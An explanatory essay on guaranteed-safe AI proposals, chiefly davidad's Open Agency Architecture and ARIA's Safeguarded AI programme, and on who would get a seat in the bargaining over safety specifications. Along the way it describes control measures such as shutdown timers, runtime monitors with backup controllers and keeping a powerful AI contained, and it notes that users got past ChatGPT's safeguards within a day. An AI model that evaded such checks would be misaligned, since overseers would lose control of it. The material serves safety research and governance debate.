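# Giving every human a seat in the bargaining behind guaranteed-safe AI

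## Where human preferences enter a guaranteed-safe AI system

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which a system is put into use only with a quantitative guarantee about its behaviour, such as a proof that the chance of its injuring someone stays below a stated figure. These approaches follow the example of aviation and nuclear power, where developers have to show that a design is safe before anyone relies on it. To prove that a system is acceptable, somebody must first define "acceptable", and people disagree about the definition. Some proposals would settle part of this disagreement through a formal bargain among the parties whom the system affects. Under the most ambitious wording, the result must be fair to all citizens, which, taken literally, means a bargain with billions of participants. What they would have to decide depends on how the rest of the system is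 designed.

### What the guarantee covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition, in which three components together produce the guarantee. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is a program that checks whether the AI meets the specification within the world model and outputs a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

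The verifier checks a *policy*, a rule that determines what the AI does next, given everything it has observed and done so far. The specification is a function that takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the number falls in a permitted range. When there are no good grounds for a single precise probability, the world model can return a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour this way, by listing the range of things people might do and requiring the specification to hold for all of them.

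*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, gives a concrete specification. It requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that someone comes to harm under the AI's control who would have escaped harm had the AI done nothing. A household whose taps would have run dry anyway therefore does not count. As written, the bound applies to even one person being worse off in this way, so benefits to a million people cannot offset an injury to one.

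Testing gives weaker assurance, because testers who find no faults may have missed some. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

A proof, however, holds only relative to the model. If the model leaves out a corroded valve, even a flawless proof gives no protection against that valve. Dalrymple and colleagues discount the guarantee to allow for such errors. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a policy proven to meet its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The guarantee therefore weakens as the number of steps grows. For a controller that acts once a day, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of model error each time, the lower bound is about 69 per cent over a year. If the daily chance of error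 is one in a hundred thousand, the bound rises to 99.6 per cent. They also recommend watching the system while it runs for signs that the model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup controller ready to take over.

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably is itself a sign that accurate world models are possible. That seems right, but trust in the guarantee depends on people being able to read and audit the model, and a model good enough to plan with need not allow that. They accept that a model that has to cover human beings may not be both accurate and readable.

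### One task through the Open Agency Architecture

The most detailed account of where a bargain would fit into the system is *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which Dalrymple published under his online name, davidad, in December 2022, before either of these documents. The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) takes its name from Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which argued that different systems should propose plans, evaluate them and carry them out, so that no single opaque agent does everything.

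davidad had a very large task in mind: using AI to end the period in which some other, badly built AI could cause a catastrophe. A region's water supply is a humbler case, and easier to follow. It is also the kind of system people in the field have in view, since Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 rewrite of ARIA's thesis, lists water and wastewater operations among possible applications. Picture one reservoir that serves a city, some irrigated farms and a fishery downstream. (The details are invented; the stages are davidad's.)

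An *agenda-setting system* first helps the parties' representatives agree on what is open to negotiation. They might include drought rationing, for example, but exclude land ownership. AI services called *modellers* then write the descriptive part of the model, which covers rainfall, pipes, evaporation and demand. People review this work much as programmers review code. To help catch mistakes, some modellers produce scenarios that the current model allows but that would surprise a human expert, such as a reservoir refilling in a dry August. A version-control system, like the software programmers use to track edits, records who has approved which piece of the model and where the parties have agreed to disagree.

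*Elicitors* help people express what they want in the formal language of the world model. Some of them also look for scenarios that satisfy every recorded wish but that people would still hate. A farmer who asked for a certain volume of water per year might see a scenario in which it all arrives in February, and amend the request. Preferences have their own version-control system because they refer to things in the model, and the model keeps changing. In *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, a plain-language explanation that davidad proofread, Kolly and Segerie compare updating preferences to "rebasing" in programming, where old edits have to be fitted onto a new version of the code. For example, if the modellers split "river flow" into volume and temperature, someone has to revisit what the fishery said about flow.

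A learning algorithm then trains inside the world model to find policies for running the reservoir that do well under various weightings of the recorded preferences, some favoring the city and others the farms. A *verified simulator* acts as its adversary by constructing ways the current policy could fail. AI heuristics speed up the search for failures, but davidad restricts their role so that a bad heuristic can only slow the check, not make it incorrect.

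Several candidates may survive, and the *bargaining solver* has to choose among them. It relies on a few ideas from economics:

- A *utility function* is a set of numbers that express how strongly a party prefers each outcome, including gambles between outcomes. If the farmers rate a full allocation at 10, half at 7 and nothing at 0, they would take a certain half over a coin toss between everything and nothing. The scale is private to each party, so a 7 from the farms and a 7 from the city need not mean equal satisfaction.
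- A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves nobody worse off, by their own preferences, and at least one person better off. When no such change remains, the policy is Pareto-optimal. Many policies can pass that test at once, including some that give nearly everything to the city.
- The *fallback point* is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Here it might be the existing timetable of releases. A party with a comfortable fallback can afford to hold out for more.
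- A *bargaining solution* is a rule that takes everyone's utilities and the fallback point and picks an option. The best known is John Nash's.

davidad's solver works out the utility of each policy to each stakeholder, meaning each party whose preferences enter the bargain, and selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution, with any random element drawn from a source that everyone can check. His description of the solver names neither a particular rule nor a fallback, and with different choices of either the farms could end up with very different amounts of water.

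The stakeholders then receive reports on the proposed policy and on what is expected to happen without it, and decide together whether to go ahead. If they do, a top-level policy sets the broad plan and delegates detailed tasks, such as opening a sluice or dosing chlorine, to narrow, short-lived controllers.

In March 2024 David "davidad" Dalrymple marked the draft as largely outdated and referred readers to his ARIA thesis, which he still regards as an open agency architecture. The thesis kept a role for bargaining in its "sociotechnical gate", where groups of stakeholders would deliberate over acceptable risks, consider bargaining solutions and make go/no-go decisions. Ammann retains bargaining as a research topic, including for cases where information about people's preferences is incomplete. The political outlook and the programme's funding have changed more. Ammann judges timely international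 consensus on such a checking procedure less likely than before, and ARIA has moved £18 million from the machine-learning part of the programme to mathematical tools, with cybersecurity as the first application.

### Limits on harm and scores for policies

People's preferences enter this process in two places. In the specification they are limits, such as a maximum level of lead in the tap water or no flooding of the lower town. In the bargain they are scores, as when the farms rate a July water release above one in May and the fishery does the reverse. A limit rules out any policy that violates it, however much everyone else likes that policy, whereas higher scores from the other parties can outweigh one party's low score. Kolly and Segerie expect most recorded preferences to be limits, because the aim is to avoid catastrophe, and a smaller number to describe what the system should achieve.

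The line between harms the specification forbids and preferences left to the bargaining is not firm. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that itself depends on utilities. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a "default utility" and some alternative would have turned out better. Whoever builds the model supplies the default, which depends on context. Suppose the farms' water allocation falls by a fifth. The cut is a harm relative to last year's supply, so the specification may forbid it. But it may not be a harm relative to a normal drought year, in which case the farmers' objection is only one of the scores weighed in the bargaining.

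A proof of safety cannot settle whose wishes to use, because the verifier takes the specification as an input. In Dalrymple's 1-in-10,000 formula, the "someone" who must not come to harm is anyone in a set of people that the specification's author has to provide. If that set omits the fishing village, the verifier will certify a policy that drains the river, with an equally rigorous proof. Dalrymple acknowledges that a recipe for making AI certifiably obey arbitrary specifications carries a substantial risk that those specifications ignore some of the people affected. The formal definition does not remove this risk either. Dalrymple and colleagues write that society's risk criteria should "ideally" come from collective deliberation, but this hope about the process gives the verifier nothing to check.

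Formal methods use a written specification, which outsiders can read and dispute more easily than the learned behavior of a neural network. Once the parties have agreed on a specification, each can check that the proposed policy satisfies it without having to trust the others. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, several of which states could ratify largely because they could verify one another's compliance.

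### How much of human values the system needs

A specification that had to capture everything people care about would be hopeless to write and probably hopeless to agree on. davidad tries to avoid this problem with the *Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis* ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions), which holds that preventing catastrophe may require capturing far less of human values than steering the whole future would. Specifically, he conjectures that there is some set of features of how events unfold, each of which people can understand, for which keeping every feature near zero would make humanity's survival very likely. He also conjectures that this is feasible with technology within reach of present science.

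Kolly and Segerie relay davidad's example that you can protect someone's hearing without understanding music, by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. For a similar rule about people in general, he suggests a ban on crossing the boundary between what goes on inside a person and what goes on outside. Violence and pandemics cross that boundary. But davidad thinks the OAA could probably not be used to stop people dying of cancer, because cancer grows inside the boundary and intervening would itself breach it. This is a large omission, and it shows how narrow the hypothesis is meant to be.

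This is still a conjecture. davidad's optimism rests mainly on Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant's mathematical work on boundaries, and on an analogy with law, where increasingly precise prohibitions seem to have reduced bad behaviour without anyone first formalising the good life. Kolly and Segerie worry about relying on a partial list of prohibitions to constrain a very powerful policy for decades. The worry is fair, because people can set a safe limit of 80 decibels only by knowing what damages an ear, and nobody has comparable knowledge of everything a superhuman planner might do.

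The hypothesis matters for the bargain because it limits what the parties have to negotiate. Hardly anyone wants a pandemic, so limits of that sort should need little negotiation. The parties would still have to choose among safe policies, and that choice can be bitterly contested, as when people share a river in a dry year. davidad also wants the specification to secure some minimum of good things, such as everyone keeping access to enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. Such a minimum would leave even less to negotiate, but it would also write the existing distribution of wealth into the safety specification, which poorer parties may not regard as neutral.

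### Why deployment has a time limit

davidad never meant the OAA to run the world for good. He describes it as a stopgap, and expects that humanity will eventually need a more ambitious way of giving AI good values. Hence his time-bound thesis: designers can train a system to perform well over a limited period without locking in arrangements that later generations cannot undo. One method, as Kolly and Segerie explain it, is to make the system's reward turn negative after a deadline unless it has wound down its work and moved towards shutdown. The result is a shutdown timer, which is less than a shutdown button (people cannot press it when they choose) but seems easier to build. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for guaranteed safe AI in general. At the end of each period the system either passes verification again or moves to a safe mode, and because each proof covers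 a shorter stretch of time, it is also easier to produce.

The length of the period is far from settled. davidad imagined that the founding coalition might give the top-level policy some number of decades, while Kolly and Segerie's example is a week, with a minute for the narrow controllers beneath it. A farmer who does badly under a one-week policy can renegotiate the next week, but under a thirty-year policy, a child born in the second year grows up with an allocation that other people negotiated before she was born. With a short term, the parties must agree again each time it runs out, and whatever the safe mode delivers to the city, the farms and the fishery when they fail to agree becomes the fallback point for the next round.

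## What the proposals ask for and whom they count

Someone has to specify the parties before a bargain can be computed. In December 2022, davidad described them as a coalition strong enough to carry out the plan, but by August 2023 the description was "all citizens". The new wording doesn't necessarily mean that every citizen takes part, because a result can be good for all citizens without each of them helping to choose it. A person has a *seat* only if their own utility function enters the calculation as a separate term. A government that holds one seat on behalf of fifty million people contributes one term, however carefully it has consulted them.

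### From a coalition to "all citizens"

In the December 2022 OAA post, davidad calls the people who take part "human representatives" and "human stakeholders". He does not say whom the representatives represent or whether an ordinary member of the public could be a stakeholder.

davidad suggests making the final decision on deployment by a weighted majority vote, or by any other rule that a weighted majority prefers. If the city in the reservoir region had 60 per cent of the weight, the farms 25 and the fishery 15, the city alone could approve a policy or change the voting rule. He doesn't say what the weights should be, but if they are unequal, a party can take part at every stage and still have almost no influence.

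In one of his hypotheses, davidad hopes that verification will become practical soon enough for a switch to the OAA to be a Pareto improvement for "an implementation-adequate coalition", meaning a group with enough power to carry out the plan. This group could be fairly small, perhaps a few governments and the companies that own the largest computers. People outside it might also benefit, but the condition does not require that they do. Here davidad is describing what would make the plan feasible, not whom it should serve. In the comments he also sketches trials in very simple model worlds, where forecasters would predict what each action leads to and "a broader group of stakeholders" would say how much they value each outcome. He does not say how broad that group should be.

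In their April 2023 explanation of the plan, Kolly and Segerie list four questions it leaves open: who the stakeholders are, how to represent them, how much weight each one gets, and how to measure what each gains or loses in a given scenario. The possible stakeholders they suggest include countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies, generations and people not yet born.

davidad wrote much of the annex to that explanation, and there he gives a partial answer. The OAA, he says, would collect separate goals, and even conflicting models of the world, from "multiple stakeholders" and then find a bargain among them. He adds a caveat: imposing the OAA is not enough, and its backers must also say "something substantive about who gets to be high-bargaining-power stakeholders". As examples he names citizens' assemblies and elected representatives.

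The phrase "high-bargaining-power" implies that other stakeholders would have less. Both of his examples are small bodies that act for a larger public. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, usually drawn by lot, who study a question and make recommendations. If a country of 60 million convenes an assembly of 150, each resident has a 1 in 400,000 chance of being chosen. If the assembly enters the bargain as one stakeholder, its members share a single seat.

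In the annex's roadmap, davidad wants the bargaining mechanism worked out before the major AI companies commit to the plan. He describes the mechanism as "a bit like the S-process", a method for dividing grant money in which a small panel of recommenders assigns values to the applicants and an algorithm combines the valuations. The S-process is a reasonable model for a negotiation among a dozen parties, but it was not designed for a whole population.

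*A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, which davidad posted in August 2023, includes the whole population. The last of its thirteen problems concerns *pivotal processes*, courses of action big enough to end the danger from badly built AI. davidad writes that there is an ethical obligation to propose processes that are "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens".

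This is the boldest wording in any of these documents, but it is also careful. It places an obligation on the people who propose a pivotal process, and the obligation concerns how the process affects citizens. It leaves open whether citizens have any part in designing the process. "As close as possible" allows for the likelihood that any plan on this scale would leave someone worse off. davidad does not say which state or states the citizens belong to, though elsewhere in the list he expects the objectives of a pivotal process to be "negotiated and agreed upon internationally", without a single world government.

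He gives two reasons for the obligation. One is moral philosophy, which he follows with a question mark and does not develop. The other is practical. The stakeholders, "including engineers and governments", need to feel good about the work and to cooperate without hiding their goals. The practical reason is persuasive, but it applies only to people whose cooperation the project needs. An engineer who thinks the plan unjust can quit, and a government can withhold its computers. A herder in Niger can do neither, so only the moral reason can justify counting her.

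davidad's proposed solution is to accept differing models and specifications from "all stakeholders" and to look for a Nash bargaining solution, with a lottery of sorts as the fallback. He has gone from citizens in the problem to stakeholders in the solution, and he does not say whether he means the same people.

### Two standards for a good result

Problem 13 calls for citizens to be better off both "by their own lights" and from "a depersonalized well-being perspective".

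The usual definition of a Pareto improvement uses the own-lights standard, which leaves the judgement to each person. davidad does not define the well-being standard. It probably means a common measure, such as years of healthy life or access to clean water, that an outsider could apply to anyone without asking what that person wants.

The two can conflict. Suppose the reservoir's planners consider two policies for the fishing village downstream:

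- The first policy moves the villagers into new houses near the city hospital. They would live four years longer on average, but all of them would rather stay on the river where their parents are buried. The policy meets the well-being standard and fails the own-lights standard.
- The second policy leaves the village alone and changes the water releases so that the catch improves, which delights everyone. It also increases a parasite in the drinking water. The villagers know about the parasite, have lived with it since childhood and regard it as a normal part of life. By their own lights they gain, and by any ordinary measure of health they lose.

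If a policy has to meet both standards, the planners must reject both of these policies and keep looking, perhaps for one that improves the catch and also pipes clean water to the village. There is a good case for requiring both, because the own-lights standard protects people from planners who think they know best, and the well-being standard protects people who have learned to expect very little. But fewer policies will meet both standards, and sometimes none will. The planners then have to fall back on "as close as possible", and davidad gives no rule for which standard should yield.

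davidad is describing Pareto improvements, which fits badly with another possible reading of "depersonalized", that an impartial observer adds up everyone's well-being without caring whose it is. Suppose a policy gives 10,000 city residents one extra year of life each and takes five years from each of 100 villagers. The total rises by 9,500 years, but the policy isn't a Pareto improvement because the villagers are worse off.

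A common measure would also help in judging whether an outcome is fair. Years of healthy life, unlike the parties' private utility scales, can be compared between people. If city residents gain two years each and farmers gain a week, an observer has grounds to call the result lopsided even though everyone is better off.

The solution davidad proposes starts from the specifications that stakeholders submit, so it accounts for what people themselves value, but it lacks a step that measures well-being on a common scale. Designers could add one in at least two ways. They could write minimum levels of health or income into the safety specification, much as davidad wanted to do with living standards in the OAA post. Or they could include a public health agency in the bargaining to argue for the villagers' health. The minimum would bind everyone, while the other parties could trade away what the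 agency asked for.

### Everyone at the table, or everyone protected

"All citizens" could mean that every citizen has a seat and the solver works with billions of utility functions. It could also mean that a much smaller number of parties negotiate and must reach a result that is good for every citizen.

The difference shows up, for example, when two countries that share a river negotiate over a dam. The first country has nine million people on the coast and one million in an upland valley that the dam would flood. The coast would get cheap electricity and the second country would get better flood control, so both governments prefer the dam to no agreement.

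If each government has one seat, the dam is a Pareto improvement because both parties gain. Losses in the valley affect the result only if the first government chooses to care about them. If each person has a seat instead, a million of the parties lose their homes, so the dam as planned is not a Pareto improvement.

Now suppose the two governments negotiate, but any deal must leave every resident at least as well off as before. The original plan fails again. The governments could rescue it by compensating the people of the valley until each of them is, in their own judgment, no worse off than without the dam. They could then split the remaining gains between the coast and the second country. The rule protects the valley's people from loss, but seats of their own would also let them hold out for a share of those gains.

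Protection makes the bargaining calculation far smaller, but it is not much easier to administer. To tell whether the people of the valley have lost anything, somebody still has to find out what they want.

Several passages favour a literal seat for each person. davidad speaks of all citizens and their own lights, and he would accept specifications from all stakeholders. Thomas Cederborg, who raised objections in the comments on the August 2023 list, took the proposal to mean that "billions of humans are negotiating" over what a powerful AI does. In his reply, davidad corrected him on the fallback but didn't address the number of negotiators, which is weak evidence either way. He also argued that a policy of hurting heretics could not be a Pareto improvement, because the heretics would be worse off than they would be without a superintelligence. He therefore applies the Pareto test to ordinary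 individuals, including unpopular ones, but this doesn't show that each of them would have a seat.

The protective reading, however, better fits the references to human representatives in 2022, to citizens' assemblies and elected politicians in April 2023, and to an international negotiation over objectives, which sounds like a task for states. It also better fits the structure of guaranteed safe AI, which already allows for protecting people who do not negotiate. Dalrymple's limit on the probability of harm could cover every human being even if the bargain had only fifty parties.

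On balance, the protective reading fits more of what davidad wrote. Problem 13, read literally, could fairly mean a bargain with billions of seats, but he has not specified one in any of these documents. When a commenter worried that much of the mathematics did not exist yet, he agreed, called the OAA more of a research agenda than an engineering plan, and put its chance of working in time at about 30 per cent.

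The AI searches for policies, but on either reading its own goals, if it has any, are not included in the calculation. The list also discusses "values handshakes", in which superintelligent systems would settle their differences by adopting a compromise between their goals. davidad thinks humans could not be full parties to such a deal. He proposes instead to keep the powerful AI contained and extract from it only plans for limited tasks that meet the specification.

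### What ARIA paid researchers to work out

When davidad (David Dalrymple) moved to ARIA, the question of representation received research funding. After feedback on the first version of his programme thesis, published in February 2024, he moved the work on stakeholder deliberation from the machine-learning area to the part of the programme that builds shared tools, where it became Technical Area 1.4 (TA1.4), "sociotechnical integration". He considered it necessary supporting work for any successful application, and wanted several academic groups to do it in the open.

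In the thesis, Dalrymple aims for AI "in service of humanity at large", but the international partnerships he was exploring during the programme were mainly with countries whose nationals can do sensitive research in Britain without special clearance. That restriction is normal for a British funder. It concerns who does the research and leaves open who will have a say over the resulting systems.

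ARIA published its call for TA1.4 proposals on 15 October 2024. It offered £3.4 million, just under 6 per cent of the programme's £59 million, for two to six teams working for up to 18 months. The official procurement notice gives 2 January 2025 as the deadline. ARIA wanted people from economics, law and the social and political sciences, and said their solutions did not have to involve AI.

Two of ARIA's questions directly concern the bargaining. The first, under "qualitative deliberation facilitation", asked which tools or processes best allow "representative input" and collective decisions about safety specifications, acceptable risks and what counts as success in a given field. The second, under "quantitative bargaining solutions", asked which methods could best handle "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences".

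The examples under the bargaining heading are technical. One is to combine several parties' *reach-avoid specifications* into a single score for a whole course of events. These specifications state what a system must achieve and what it must never do along the way. For the reservoir, the farms might ask for full irrigation ponds by June with no week below a set river flow, and the fishery might ask for a different flow and date. Another example is to train policies for several objectives at once and find the one that implements a chosen bargain in a reasonable number of steps. Both methods require the parties and their preferences to be known already. ARIA left the choice of parties to the deliberation side, where it asked for representative input, which a well-chosen sample could provide.

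Another question in the call concerned *societal risk curves*, which engineers use for nuclear plants and aviation. These plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. To use invented figures, a regulator might tolerate an accident with ten or more deaths once in ten thousand years, but one with a thousand or more deaths only once in a million. This is close to the depersonalised perspective of problem 13, since each death counts the same whoever dies. That perspective can miss how the danger is distributed. Two dams may have identical curves even if one spreads the danger over a whole country and the other puts all of it on a single village.

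ARIA also asked how to govern the organisations that build these systems, and how to share the benefits if AI automates large areas of work. One suggestion was unemployment insurance for particular occupations, which would give workers some protection but no say over the policy that replaced them.

ARIA chose six teams, the most that the call allowed:

- Cullen O'Keefe, at the Institute for Law & AI, leads a project on law-following AI.
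- Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, at the Meaning Alignment Institute, are building up a research field around better formal models of society.
- Alex Petropoulos, at the Centre for Future Generations, works on AI-enabled governance for organisations that do advanced AI research.
- Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe, at the University of Birmingham, and Yang Zhang, at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, work on verifying AI safety while preserving privacy.
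- Markus Brill, at the University of Warwick, applies social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, to preferences about AI safety.
- Aviv Ovadya, at the AI & Democracy Foundation, works on specifications that come out of public deliberation, and on the infrastructure for producing them.

Brill and Ovadya's work comes closest to the problem of a bargain among many people, and their methods bear on how to compute one. Judging by the projects' titles, none of the six teams set out to give every affected person a seat, and ARIA had not asked them to.

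### After the pivot

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, davidad explains why he then gave up the programme's machine-learning effort. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He also hoped the tools would help people oversee AI research, but he did not discuss who should have a say in what the systems do.

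ARIA later dropped its planned second call for applications in cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical equipment. On 30 April 2026, ARIA (2026) reported that davidad had handed the programme over to Nora Ammann after almost three years as its director. He is now a technical adviser. The call for cybersecurity proposals followed on 20 May, and ARIA is now funding eight projects with £22 million, more than six times the sum it offered for TA1.4. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android phones.

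The bargain is probably less urgent for the programme now that ARIA has dropped the cyber-physical call, because this put off the applications in which a bargaining method would have had real disagreements to resolve. Almost everyone who owns a phone wants its software to be free of exploitable bugs, so a team can write that specification without settling many disputes. For an electricity grid, someone has to decide which districts lose power first in a shortage.

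Ammann still addresses the subject in the May 2026 thesis, describing success for TA1.4 as specifications that reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This standard differs from the one in problem 13. "Affected publics" are groups that vary with the application. "Would endorse on reflection" is a prediction about what people would accept if they thought it over, which researchers might estimate from a sample without asking everyone. An affected public as a whole could endorse something that a minority within it rejects. Under the own-lights standard, each member of that minority would count separately.

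The current status of TA1.4 is less clear. When ARIA announced the change of director, it promised that contracts, funding and objectives for teams in the tools area would stay the same. If the six teams started in spring 2025, as planned, their eighteen months would have run out around autumn 2026. ARIA had also planned a second phase, with another £1 million, to evaluate how Safeguarded AI systems affect society, and expected to open that call around late 2026. The current programme page mentions neither that call nor TA1.4. In May, Ammann described the whole tools area as fully funded, which could mean that the £1 million is set aside or that ARIA no longer plans to offer it.

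The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann has left open whether there will be another call for applications before then. If there is one and it extends to something like a power grid, the teams could finally apply their work on deliberation and social choice to a case in which the people affected want different things.

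## Deciding who gets a seat and who speaks for those who cannot

Taking "all citizens" literally would require a list of them, and no such list exists. The phrase also excludes stateless people, who are not citizens of any country. Listing every living human would include them, but that is a much bigger job than any government has attempted.

### How many people, and how well counted

For 2026, INED's *All countries*, a data page from France's demographic institute that reproduces the UN's central projection, gives a world population of 8.30 billion, with 16.0 births and 7.7 deaths per thousand people. That works out at about 133 million births and 64 million deaths in the year. Some very large groups would be hard to seat:

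- Nearly 2 billion people are children under 15. UNFPA's *World Population Dashboard*, from the UN's population agency, puts them at 24 per cent of the 2025 population.
- More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification*, which uses data from 2024. Over half of them are children whose births nobody registered.
- About 2 billion people are offline in 2026, as ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates.

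These groups overlap, so adding them up would greatly overstate the total. For example, an unregistered baby in a village without a signal belongs to all three.

The population total is partly guesswork. The UN Statistics Division's *Population and Vital Statistics Report* (2026) dates the latest census to 1979 in Afghanistan, 1984 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 2006 in Nigeria. Of 240 countries and areas, 29 had no figures for births in any year from 2010 to 2024. The Congolese census counted 29.9 million people, and the UN projects 4.6 million births there in 2026, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*.

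Projections can also be wrong even where records are good. Sözcü reports that the UN expects about 1.05 million births in Türkiye in 2026, although the country's statisticians recorded only 895,374 in 2025. Demographers can tolerate an error of that size, but organisers who relied on the projection might hold about 150,000 seats for babies who don't exist. They would also have to make sure that each person counts only once, and checking that worldwide is an unsolved problem.

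### How quickly the list goes out of date

Births and deaths together change about 197 million entries a year, or 2.4 per cent of the list. Children also take over the seats that others held for them when they turn 18. UNICEF puts the world's child population at around 2.3 billion, so if their ages are spread evenly, nearly 130 million do this each year, which brings the yearly changes to about 4 per cent of all seats. Even under the one-week policies that Kolly and Segerie use as an example, 2.5 million people would be born and 1.2 million would die before the next round.

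Over a ten-year deployment, at 2026 rates, about 1.3 billion people would be born and 640 million would die. By the end, roughly one in seven people alive would have been born after the parties chose the policy. Another 1.3 billion would have come of age under terms that somebody else accepted for them. Only about six in ten people alive in the final year would have been adults with their own seats when the policy began.

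This turnover might barely change which policy the solver picks, because newcomers may want much the same things as their parents. But a Pareto improvement has to hold for each person separately, and the first calculation didn't test whether it holds for the newcomers.

If the list closes at the start of each term, a child born during the term waits half a term for a seat on average, or six months under a one-year policy and five years under a ten-year one. Admitting people continuously would remove the wait, but every newcomer could then reopen a settled bargain. A reasonable compromise is to close the list but have the safety specification protect newborns from their first day.

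Newcomers also inherit the results of earlier rounds. If the bargainers dam a river in the first round, a child who joins in the second has a fallback point that already includes the dam.

Repeating the bargain also shifts weight between regions. By INED's figures, Africa has 19 per cent of the world's people and 36 per cent of its births, and its population is growing by 2.2 per cent a year while Europe's is shrinking slightly. With one seat per person, Europe would have its largest share in the first round, so it would have good reason to ask for long terms between bargains, while African countries would have reason to want short ones.

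### What an empty seat does to the calculation

Someone who doesn't vote in an election leaves the decision to those who do, but not taking part causes more difficulty in a bargain based on gains. The Nash bargaining solution, which davidad proposes, picks the policy that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the fallback point, and excludes any policy that leaves a party below that point.

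Suppose a shepherd without a phone waters his flock at a spring below the reservoir. Policy A gives a city resident and a farmer 6 points each above the fallback, but it dries up the spring. Policy B gives them 5 points each above the fallback and improves the spring. The shepherd would rate A 5 points below the fallback and B 2 points above it, but nobody has asked him, so the result depends on the scores the organisers enter for him.

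| Entry for the shepherd | Policy A | Policy B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| His real wishes | Excluded, he loses 5 | 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 | B |
| No entry | 6 × 6 = 36 | 5 × 5 = 25 | A |
| Indifferent to everything | 6 × 6 × 0 = 0 | 5 × 5 × 0 = 0 | Tie |
| Refuses everything | Excluded | Excluded | Fallback |
| A copy of the farmer's answers | 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | A |
| A standard need for water | Excluded, he loses water | 5 × 5 × 1 = 25 | B |

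If the organisers record him as indifferent, his gain is zero under every policy. Every product is then zero, so the solver cannot rank the policies. To break the tie, the organisers have to remove his term, which treats him like someone they never listed, and he loses his spring even though indifference seemed the neutral choice. If they record him as refusing, he keeps the spring, but the other two lose everything they stood to gain because one letter went unanswered.

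Survey researchers often fill gaps in their data with the answers of similar people. This works when the missing people resemble the ones who replied, and here they probably don't. IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) reports ITU's finding that 93 per cent of people in high-income countries use the internet, against 32 per cent in low-income ones. The people missing from an online exercise would therefore tend to be poorer and more likely to depend on something like a spring.

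The standard entry does best in this example because the organisers guessed correctly that a shepherd needs water. If he had been about to sell his flock and move to the city, they would have protected a spring he no longer cared about, and the other two would have lost a point each. That mistake is much less harmful than the others, which is a good reason to make a standard set of interests the default.

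### Children

Leaving children out would remove nearly a quarter of the seats, and countries with young populations would lose the most. It would also exclude the people who will live longest with the results. The alternatives are to assign children a standard set of interests, such as food, schooling and safety, or to let a guardian fill each child's seat.

Political theorists have argued about a similar idea for decades. In *Pronatalist Policies in Low-Fertility Countries* (1986), the demographer Paul Demeny suggested letting parents vote on behalf of their children, so that politicians would give more attention to the young. John Wall, in *Give Children the Vote* (2021), proposes giving everyone a vote at birth, which a parent or guardian would cast until the child claims it. The usual objection is that this just gives parents extra votes.

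In a Nash bargain, a parent who also fills a child's seat can get a larger share. Suppose a childless woman and a father with one daughter are dividing 60 units of water. They get nothing if they fail to agree, and each unit is worth the same to whoever gets it. With one seat each, they get 30 units each. If the father also fills his daughter's seat and copies his own answers into it, his gain enters the product twice, so he gets 40 units and the woman gets 20. That seems fair if he shares the water equally with his daughter, since each person then has 20 units, but he could also keep both shares for himself.

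A guardian's seat therefore serves a child only as well as the guardian does. The safer design would add a standard minimum, so that a father could argue for more water or a better school but not trade away his daughter's safety. Older children could also partly speak for themselves. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) requires states to give a child's views weight according to age and maturity, and a designer could imitate this by letting the child's own answers count for more each year.

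### Adults who can no longer decide

People with severe dementia, unlike infants, could once make their own choices. *Deciding for Others* (1989), by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, gives a proxy three guides: instructions the person left in advance, the choice the person would have made if able, and the person's best interests. A proxy for an infant can use only the last.

An adult's past convictions can conflict with their present wishes. A retired fisherman who campaigned against the dam all his life might now have severe dementia and spend contented afternoons beside the new lake. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the convictions a person held while competent should govern, even against their apparent later wishes. Rebecca Dresser objected in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that this neglects the interests of the patient who is alive now. davidad's "own lights" standard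 doesn't settle which of the fisherman's views should enter the bargain.

The law is also divided on how proxies should decide. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires them to act in the person's best interests. In 2014, the committee that monitors the UN's disability convention told states to rely instead on the best interpretation of the person's own will and preferences. Under the English act, a court can authorise a deputy to sell an incapacitated man's house, but nobody may vote on his behalf. Like a vote, a seat in the bargain gives its holder a say over other people. But its main purpose is to stop a policy from leaving the holder worse off, which makes it more like a decision about their own property. The case for allowing a proxy is therefore stronger here than in an election.

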